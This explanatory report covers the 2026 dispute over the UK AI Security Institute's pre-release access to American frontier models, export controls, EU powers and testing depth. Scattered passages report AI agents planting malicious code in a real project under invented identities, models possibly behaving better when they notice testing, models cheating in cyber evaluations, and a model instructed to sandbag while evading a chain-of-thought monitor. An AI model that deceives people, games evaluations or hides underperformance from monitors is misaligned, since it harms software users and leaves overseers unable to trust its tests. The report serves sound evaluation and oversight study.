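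According to Stan, a senior administration official whom Politico did not name gave two reasons for the request: the developers are "American companies", and the White House wanted US systems to be secure before partners received the models. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, also gave the security reason.

The companies' nationality alone does not explain why anyone would be safer if Washington went first, but it matters more when combined with who can act on a bad result. The US government can stop American companies from giving a model to foreigners, and did so for a time in June, while AISI can only advise. If there is time for just one government to test a model properly before release, it makes sense to choose the one that could hold the model back.

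The security reason is that early access gives a government time to protect itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model at the centre of the dispute, shows why a few weeks might matter. In one test, Anthropic gave the model known crashes in an older version of the Firefox browser and asked it to write exploits, programs that turn a flaw into control of the software. With its safeguards off, the model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Real attacks would be harder, because Mozilla had already fixed these flaws and the test left out some of the browser's defences. Even so, a government that has such a model for a month can search its own networks for weaknesses before more people get it.

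This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because Americans and Britons use much of the same software. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, for example, users in both countries get the fix. A head start is most useful for systems that only the US government runs, and an ally has little reason to resent the US having one there.

Each new recipient is also another place from which a model might leak, though AISI is not obviously the weakest point. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, as saying that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

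Washington could also have pointed to AISI's record, though the official's reported reasons did not include it. In August AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

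A government could reasonably hesitate to send a stronger model to the same laboratory a few weeks later. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed similar containment failures in tests in the United States. Poor containment is a reason to set security conditions for every tester, including American ones.

Some of the resistance to foreign testing is more about foreign control than security. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On this view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* set out his argument two weeks before the White House request became public.

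Trump has similarly said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Finishing the American review faster would not answer that objection. If the objection is to foreigners judging American products at all, it will still apply after the review.

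### What the allies answer

The British government replies that the risks cross borders and that no country can deal with them alone, according to a Cabinet Office spokesperson in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Other allies had reacted similarly to the first Mythos model. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called it serious enough to deserve the attention of all finance ministers.

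That is a good argument for letting allies test, but it does not settle who should go first. To settle that, Britain also has to argue that a late test cannot inform a release. Ticong points out that an institute shut out before launch misses the period in which the developer can still change the safeguards. Anthropic said in September 2025 that findings from government testers informed changes to its defences.

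Both sides could get what they want if the developer waited long enough after the American review to release the model. If that review ended three weeks before release, AISI could still run a quick round of automated tests and report in time. If it ended the day before, the British results would be useful only for later repairs. The executive order of June 2026 sets aside no time for allies after the American review, so an ally that tests second can easily finish too late to report before release.

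Washington may also lose out when a developer withholds a model from AISI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. This suggests that a developer that leaves AISI out gets less testing in total. It does not show that Britain is better at testing than the US government as a whole, because the comparison excludes the NSA, which runs the classified tests under the executive order.

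The public also learns less from a classified review, which may protect American networks very well but gives a British hospital or bank no information. According to PoliticsHome, AISI's report on the first Mythos model was the world's only independent assessment of what that model could do.

### From Astra to the White House request

At the start of September, AISI still had early access to at least one leading model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the Cabinet Office said on the record that AISI had tested it before its public release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. If a rule requiring AISI to wait already existed, it had not stopped the institute from testing a model this dangerous before release.

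Anthropic had released its own new model two days earlier, in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is the public version, with extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with some of those safeguards relaxed, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted American organisations. By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release. Jones (2026) wrote in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

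The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, but AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that his institute lacked access. Anthropic did not explain why it withheld access. In its launch announcement, it said only that it was "co-ordinating with the US government" to bring in more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

AISI, like anyone else, could still examine Fable 5.1 from 1 September, and the two versions have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). But the institute had lost the chance to test the model in the weeks before launch, and it had lost access to the version with fewer safeguards. Losing that version was serious for cyber work, because Fable 5.1 passes blocked requests to an older, weaker model. A tester who asks it for an exploit therefore mostly measures the older model and the filter. Anthropic did have outside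 testers before the launch. Its system card lists METR and the private firms Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan.

The Financial Times reported that officials in London privately feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Publicly, the Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and cited the Astra test as evidence that Britain was still involved. The government had no power to demand the model, so it had little to gain from a public quarrel with the company that owned it.

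Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent testing. The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might see American software earlier if it regulated online speech differently. McBride thought the episode was "just the start of what is to come" and called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

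The next launches came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models related to Astra. Two days later Politico reported the request to withhold new models and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. Both the confirmation and the American defence of the request came from unnamed officials, though they spoke for different governments and agreed on the main point.

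It is less clear which models the request covered. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took it to include the three models from 22 September, but those were already out when Politico's story appeared. Either the White House made the request some time before the press learned of it, or the request mainly concerned later models. No account gives the date the White House first approached the companies.

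That missing date also matters for Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that the White House instruction prompted Anthropic to hold the model back, and Kommersant gives the same order of events. Politico says only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. If the White House had already made its request by 1 September, it is odd that OpenAI let AISI test Astra at about the same time. Perhaps American testers had already finished with Astra, or the White House had spoken only to Anthropic.

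Another possible explanation does not involve the White House. After the accident in AISI's laboratory, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls, and Mythos 5.1 may have fallen within that pause. This explanation fits less well with the Financial Times' report that comparable American organisations did get the model, and with Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the US government. Washington probably influenced the decision, but the evidence does not show that this request caused it.

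### Had it been the policy all along?

The official told Politico that having the US review models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The AI Security Institute's earlier access to models makes this claim hard to accept without qualification. The institute published results in November 2025 from a pre-release copy of Claude Opus 4.5, and it had the first Mythos model in April 2026. It also tested Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had limited that model to selected American organisations after a US government review. Ticong asked why Mythos 5.1 should be different.

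None of these cases disproves the official's claim. American testers may have gone first each time and finished early enough for AISI to test each model before release, and that may be what happened with Mythos 5. Checking the claim properly would require the dates on which each government started and finished testing, which neither has published.

A formal policy on "every" frontier model would also have covered only a few launches, because the American review under the executive order dates only from June 2026. Earlier cooperation was sometimes quite different. In late 2024, under the previous administration, the British and American institutes tested two models jointly.

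The statement is believable if it means that the US government preferred to examine models first, but the evidence is against the stronger reading, that developers had always withheld their models from AISI until the US government had finished examining them. If they had, the White House would hardly have needed to ask them to, and the UK government would not have been so surprised.

### How access came back

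News of the administration's reversal also came from a newspaper. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI models before release. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times. The clearest on-the-record confirmation came from the British side, when Narayan promised that month to keep testing models before release.

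Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which is the time between the Politico story and the Telegraph's. The gap may have been longer. AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 by 1 September, and if the White House was responsible for that, the interruption lasted about six weeks.

According to Butcher, the Telegraph credited the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. This is the only direct explanation on record, but it deserves some caution because a story praising a minister on the eve of his speech may well have come from his own side. Reuters saw the change as part of a softer American line on international AI safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. It is also possible that the American tests were complete, since the White House had asked companies to wait until then.

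These accounts have different implications for the next model. If American testers had simply finished, the same delay could recur with every launch. If Narayan persuaded officials in Washington, Britain's access depends partly on his staying on good terms with them. The reports also leave open whether the United States still expects to test first, since the administration could drop its objection to British testing before release and still keep its priority.

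The British government did not respond by seeking a legal right to access. On 12 October Narayan was due to say in a London speech that the leading AI companies must strengthen their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. He planned to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the duty on operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. As Butcher describes them, the amendments concern companies that run power or water systems, so they would not have obliged Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1.

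Burnham's plans were more ambitious and further off. At the United Nations in September, he pledged to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue common safety standards. The two governments had settled their dispute over access, but the underlying disagreement remained. Trump preferred to let American developers largely police themselves, and presided over a signing in Washington at which they promised to do so.

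While the request stood, AISI still published a critical study of how GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulated attacks. The study came out on 28 September, four days after the Politico story, and AISI regained access two weeks later. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that AISI must flatter developers to keep its access, although the White House, not OpenAI, had caused the interruption.

It is not publicly known whether AISI ever received the missing models. In late November its blog had no post on Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5, though the institute does not publish everything it tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) offers one faint hint that AISI had moved on to newer models. It reports that in October AISI and Anthropic disagreed over whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests because training had improved them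 or because they had noticed that they were being tested. Those models might include Mythos 5.1, but they might equally be ones that anybody could use.

### The power of an informal request

Nothing in the public record suggests that the White House used a legal order to block AISI's access. Butcher says it "ordered" the companies to stop, but Politico reported that it "asked" them, and the companies did not object. The administration had acted similarly over the summer, when it was reportedly choosing who could use new models. It asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews. Yet a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

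Both accounts can be true, because a company may be free to refuse a request and still find it unwise to do so. Anthropic had seen in June how quickly Washington could cut off its foreign customers, and helping a British laboratory was a poor reason to risk that again. A request also gives AISI less to challenge than an order would, because it need not state which models it covers or when it expires, and there may be no document for a court or a parliamentary committee to examine.

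The mandatory testing Newton-Rex proposed would have given Britain more leverage in the dispute without necessarily ending it. Britain could forbid the sale of an untested model at home. But if Washington told the developer not to share the model, the company would have to defy one government, delay its British launch or cancel it. Britain would still have to negotiate for access.

The Next Web had suggested checking whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before release, to tell if Mythos 5.1 was an exception. That model was Opus 5.5, and according to Kelly, it did not. By then the decision no longer seemed to be Anthropic's alone.

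## What law and agreements require

Advance access rests mostly on promises that nobody can enforce. British law could not have made Anthropic show Opus 5.5 to AISI, and no agreement between the British and US governments stopped the White House from asking the company to wait. Two sets of rules do carry penalties for developers. US export controls can forbid a company to share a model with foreigners, and the European Union's AI Act can force a company to give evaluators access to its model, though generally only after release.

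| Instrument | Who agrees or must do what | Before or after release | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul commitments, 2023–24 | Developers: work with governments on tests, report on risks | Both | Public criticism |
| UK memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Company and government: collaborate on research and share information | Not specified | No legal consequence |
| UK memorandum with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Google DeepMind: give AISI "priority technical access" | Not specified | No legal consequence |
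| UK partnership with Microsoft, May 2026 | Microsoft and AISI: study test methods and safeguards | Not specified | None announced |
| UK–US memorandum, April 2024 | The two institutes: test jointly, share access to models | Not specified | No legal consequence |
| US agreements with developers, 2024 and 2026 | Developers: let the American centre test models | Both | None announced |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers, if they wish: give the US government a preview | Before, for up to 30 days | None |
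| US export directive, 12–30 June 2026 | Anthropic: give two models to no foreigner without a licence | Both | Criminal and civil penalties |
| EU AI Act | Developers selling in the EU: give access for evaluation on demand | After | Fines |

### Britain's agreements with developers

The commitments that developers made at the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits are political statements, and no court or regulator can hear a complaint about them. They are also loosely worded. For example, a company that reports that no outsiders took part in testing has kept its Seoul promise to say whether any did. A breach can bring little worse than bad press and a letter from parliamentarians, both of which Google received after it published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late.

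AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), signed memoranda with three leading developers in 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February, is mainly about using AI in public services and the wider economy. On AI's risks, Anthropic and the government agreed only to "continue their research collaboration" through AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in July, is even more tentative, listing things that joint work "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information. Neither of these memoranda mentions access to models.

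AISI had access despite this omission, since it was already testing models from both companies. The memoranda also allow separate, binding agreements, and AISI has probably signed some to protect the companies' secrets. But a confidentiality agreement mainly restricts the tester. It would cover a model that the company had decided to share, without obliging the company to share the next one.

Google DeepMind went further in December 2025 by agreeing to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). The memorandum runs for 36 months, until about the end of 2028.

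The memorandum does not define "priority", which could mean that AISI sees a model weeks before customers do, or only that its requests are handled first once the model is out. It also does not specify whether AISI gets a helpful-only version. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), emphasizes research. It promises access to "proprietary models, data and ideas" to speed up joint studies, and describes this as a step beyond the testing that the company and AISI had done together since 2023. "Proprietary" covers the Gemini models that customers already use as well as unreleased ones, so this wording does not commit the company to giving AISI access before release.

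If Google DeepMind stopped giving access, the government would have few ways to respond. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding. It also provides that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competing for public contracts, which rules out the most obvious way to reward cooperation or punish its withdrawal.

The arrangement with Microsoft is vaguer. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes work on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* covers this partnership and a new American one, and adds that the work will include tests of the company's frontier models, but gives no timing. The US government, by contrast, announced that its agreement with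 Microsoft provides for evaluations before release. Microsoft may well have offered AISI the same, but neither AISI's nor Microsoft's public description of the British partnership commits the company to it.

### Planned British legislation

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could give AISI the power to make a company hand over a model. In autumn 2026 the government had not yet decided how much to legislate. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers on 8 October as struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Five days later, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the government planned to change existing legislation and set up new arrangements for responding to incidents.

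One of those changes may matter a great deal for AISI. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October that would give it "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This goes much further than the duty on power and water companies to report AI-related breaches, which Narayan had been due to announce that month. Smith's piece is an opinion article against the clause, so Smith had reason to stress its breadth. If the description is right, though, Britain would gain the kind of power that AISI lacks, through a cybersecurity bill instead of a dedicated AI law.

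A power to test "platforms" might still not cover an unreleased model. The wording would have to apply to products not yet on sale in Britain, and the government would need a way to penalise a company with few staff or assets in the country. Enforcement is easiest against a developer that wants British customers, because the government can threaten its sales.

No such power was in force by mid-November. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. "Lack of statutory powers for model access" is one of them. The committee lists pre-release safety evidence and a "power to stop" as separate gaps. With a right of access alone, AISI could find a serious danger before release and still have to rely on the developer to delay the launch.

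Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected mandatory testing in December and said Britain could not pass an AI law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Parliament could pass one. His worry about losing access to new models is a stronger objection to requiring every model to pass a test before sale than to a power the government could use selectively, so he could oppose mandatory testing and still support the October clause.

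### Can one government pass a model to another?

If companies cannot be made to share models with AISI, AISI might instead get access through the American centre. The best support for this is the memorandum the UK and US signed in April 2024. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes it as an agreement to test advanced models jointly, exchange research and staff, and "share model access".

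Those three words are the clearest public statement that one institute could share its access with the other, but they do not settle whose permission is needed. A government institute holds an unreleased model on terms set by the developer, so it can normally pass on only what the developer allows. The institutes have shared results in this way at least once, when AISI sent US AISI its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Sending a report is much easier than sending a model because the developer can check the report for secrets first.

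In August 2024, US AISI signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. It said it planned to give the companies safety feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The plan implied that the two institutes would discuss results, but it gave the British institute no right of access to the models.

The American agreements have since changed. On 5 May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before release and study them afterwards. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. NIST also said the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match new instructions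 from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan.

NIST's announcement describes only American participants in the tests. Evaluators can come from across the federal government, and a task force of experts from several agencies gives feedback. The agreements support testing in classified settings, which makes it harder to show the results to anyone without the right clearance, including most of AISI's staff. One stated aim is to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", and an administration that thinks about tests in those terms may not want to share every result.

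The most recent general agreement between the two countries is weaker on this point than the 2024 summary because it has no clause on sharing models. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, signed at Chequers in September 2025, the two institutes are to work on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The memorandum is not binding, either side can end it by written notice, and cooperation must stay within national law. The two governments agreed that it would not alter their existing agreements, so it did not cancel the earlier promise to share access.

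Other allies have signed similar texts. Britain and Australia aim to share information on new capabilities and risks, and on good testing practice (Australian Government, *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security*, 2026). The Australian Government (2026) also published a statement of shared intent with Anthropic in April. Japan's institute agreed with Anthropic to exchange information on evaluation methods (Japan AISI, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました*, 2025). Information about capabilities could include test results, but information about methods need not include any model.

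The published wording permits the British and American institutes to share access and results if the developer agrees and national law allows it, but it doesn't require them to. An ally that wants to be sure of seeing a model is better off dealing directly with the developer, as AISI does.

### The American preview

The executive order of June 2026 comes closest to a general American procedure for unreleased models. It defines a "covered frontier model" only by advanced cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping people make biological weapons.

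The government's preview lasts at most 30 days. An earlier version of the order reportedly set 90 days, but this was cut after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, asks in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* whether 30 days is what a cyber review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable".

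The order does not define the "trusted partners" who receive a model after the preview, or require them to be American, so an allied institute could qualify. But partners get early access in order to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which suits a power company or a bank better than a foreign testing laboratory. If AISI counted as a trusted partner, the order's timetable would give it access after the US government. Otherwise, the order would not restrict when the developer could share the model with AISI.

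The US government could not freely share what it receives in the preview, because the order makes access subject to confidentiality, nondisclosure and use restrictions. These protect the developer, but they would also give American officials a reason to refuse an ally who asked for the results.

The executive order's framework is voluntary, and the order creates no right that a company or a foreign government could enforce against the United States. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* gives 1 August as the deadline for the detailed framework. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a law that imposes mandatory requirements.

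### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. At 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could have either model. A jailbreak of Fable 5 had prompted the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the jailbreak. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

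The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a particular company, usually in private, that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This letter covered all foreigners worldwide, rather than particular buyers as those had.

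The ban also covered foreigners in the United States. Under a rule on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The ban therefore applied to some of Anthropic's employees. It also applied to organisations outside the United States, including AISI. Chatham House pointed out that restrictions of this kind shut out foreign safety institutes and weaken the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

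According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic could apply for individual licences through a government website and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, and within hours it had switched off both models for everyone.

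Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption that would give Britain access, but an anonymous source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of it, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. No ally is known to have received an exemption. Even parts of the US government lost access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that some NSA analysts could no longer use Mythos 5.

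The first exemptions came on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter made no exemption for Fable 5. The partners were all American organisations, so the British government's testers could not use Mythos 5, although a British engineer working for one of the partners could.

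Commerce ended the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's explanation that officials had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion here means a model reaching people who should not have it. Lutnick did not concede that Commerce had lacked the authority to impose the controls, so the withdrawal would not stop Commerce from sending another letter.

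### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers doubted from the start that the directive was lawful. Commerce cited two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, allows a licence requirement where an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* lists China, Russia and Venezuela among them. The second power is a poor basis for denying Britain access, unless Commerce could show that a model shared with a British institute was likely to reach one of those countries.

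The larger problem is that someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights. The user sends a prompt to the developer's computers and gets text back. Mayer Brown cites three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce's export bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

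The government could argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that a model's replies are themselves controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers, so that using a model becomes a way of copying it. The Harvard essay finds the distillation argument unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports leave out the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the original code from it.

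Whether AISI's access would count as an export depends on the kind of access. Sending AISI a copy of the weights would very likely be an export. If its staff tested the model on the developer's servers, as outside testers usually do, the developer could argue that nothing had left the country. This gives developers a legal reason, as well as commercial ones, not to give foreign testers the weights.

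The argument has had little practical effect so far, because the developer would have to be willing to make it. Anthropic obeyed the letter first and negotiated afterwards. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, challenged the controls in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew them a week later, so a court no longer had an immediate reason to decide the question. A developer that receives another such letter will also have to choose between obeying a doubtful rule and accepting the certain consequences of defying it, and a foreign institute will have no say in the decision.

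### Europe's power to demand access

The EU, unlike Britain, has the legal power to compel developers to give it access to their models. Under Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It can bring in independent experts and require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

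The AI Office can evaluate a model only if the documents it has received are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Developers' duties under the Act began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The Commission had held these powers for only a few weeks when the US government asked developers to hold back models from AISI.

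The European Commission's power to test models under Article 92 of the EU AI Act starts too late for advance access. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks once it knows that a model will meet the Act's criteria for "systemic risk", which can happen during training. The Commission may therefore learn that a powerful model is coming, but it cannot use Article 92 to test the model at that stage. The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply, does cover outside testing before release.

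The AI Office's authority to demand access to a model depends largely on whether the model is on sale in the EU. When Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations, it had not put that version on sale in the EU, so the office would have had little basis for demanding it. Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, was on sale there. The office could perhaps have argued that evaluating Fable 5.1 properly required seeing it without its extra safeguards. That would be an ambitious use of a new power, and a US export directive could still forbid Anthropic to comply.

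RUSI thinks the European approach has a clear advantage over the American order because the law is published, so companies can see what officials may ask for and why. But RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. This somewhat supports the British view that companies show more to a body that cannot punish them, although RUSI does not name the companies or say what they held back. AISI has had access before release to models that the AI Office had no legal right to see, although the AI Office, unlike AISI, can insist on seeing a model once Europeans are using it.

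## How deep the access goes and how long it lasts

Britain's published agreements with developers do not specify which version of a model AISI will receive or how long AISI will have to test it, and those details largely determine what the tests can show.

### What each level of access shows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed common names for the levels of access. Black-box access lets testers send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's workings or exert some control over them, including by training the model further. White-box access lets them inspect and change everything inside the model.

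Ordinary queries are the simplest form of black-box access. They test the safeguards fairly, because a customer could also get anything dangerous that a tester gets from the finished product. But they are a poor measure of the model's abilities, which refusals can hide.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a model's refusals can affect its test score. OpenAI asked Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge involved in making a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, well below the expert benchmark of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%, well above the benchmark.

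A helpful-only model removes most of that doubt. Testers learn little from it about how safe the public version is, so they need both.

A finished product usually has several layers of protection, including refusals trained into the model and separate filters that check prompts and replies. Testers who can switch the filters on and off can find out which layer stopped an attack and what an attacker would gain by getting past it. By June 2024, Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its filters down or off, according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, though the trained refusals stayed in place.

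Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples that the testers choose. It can bring out abilities that no prompt had revealed, so failure after serious fine-tuning is much better evidence that a model can't do something than failure with prompting alone. Fine-tuning is most relevant when customers will be able to do it too. Otherwise testers may measure an ability that only someone who stole the weights could use.

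Outside testers can check their own work against the developer's test results. If the company's staff got much higher scores on a similar task, the outsiders have probably not drawn out the model's full ability. They can check more when the company discloses more. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI assured the private testing organisation METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. With full reports and transcripts, METR could also have looked for mistakes in OpenAI's methods.

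Testers with access to a model's weights or internal activity might be able to detect when it underperforms on purpose. They can also check its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of them for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it would underperform on purpose unprompted.

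As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a model with private weights, according to Charnock and colleagues. They suggest that testers could do this through the developer's servers, so the weights never leave the company.

### Why a shallow test can miss what users later find

Testers see only a tiny fraction of what a model will produce. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* considers a model that plants a security hole in about one of every million coding requests. If testers make 10,000 such requests, they have about a 1% chance of seeing at least one planted hole (1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000). If customers then make 100 million requests, they can expect about 100 planted holes.

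Grey-box access can help with this problem. Some developers have let outsiders see the probability that a model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word. Testers who know which output to look for can then detect a small chance of it without waiting for it to appear.

Cost is another limit. AI agents often do better when they can use more computing power on a task, and standard tests cap how much they may use. In 2026 AISI found that raising the cap changed agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A tester with a week and a limit on usage may therefore measure less capability than an attacker with more money and no deadline could get from the same model.

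A quick test also covers fewer subjects. AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence of how the model would do in others. A model can also gain abilities after release, so AISI suggested in 2024 that testers examine it again when the developer adds new tools or outsiders find better ways to use it.

Rushed testing can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that cheats may get credit for a skill it doesn't have, and testers need time to read the records and catch the cheating.

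### What AISI asked for

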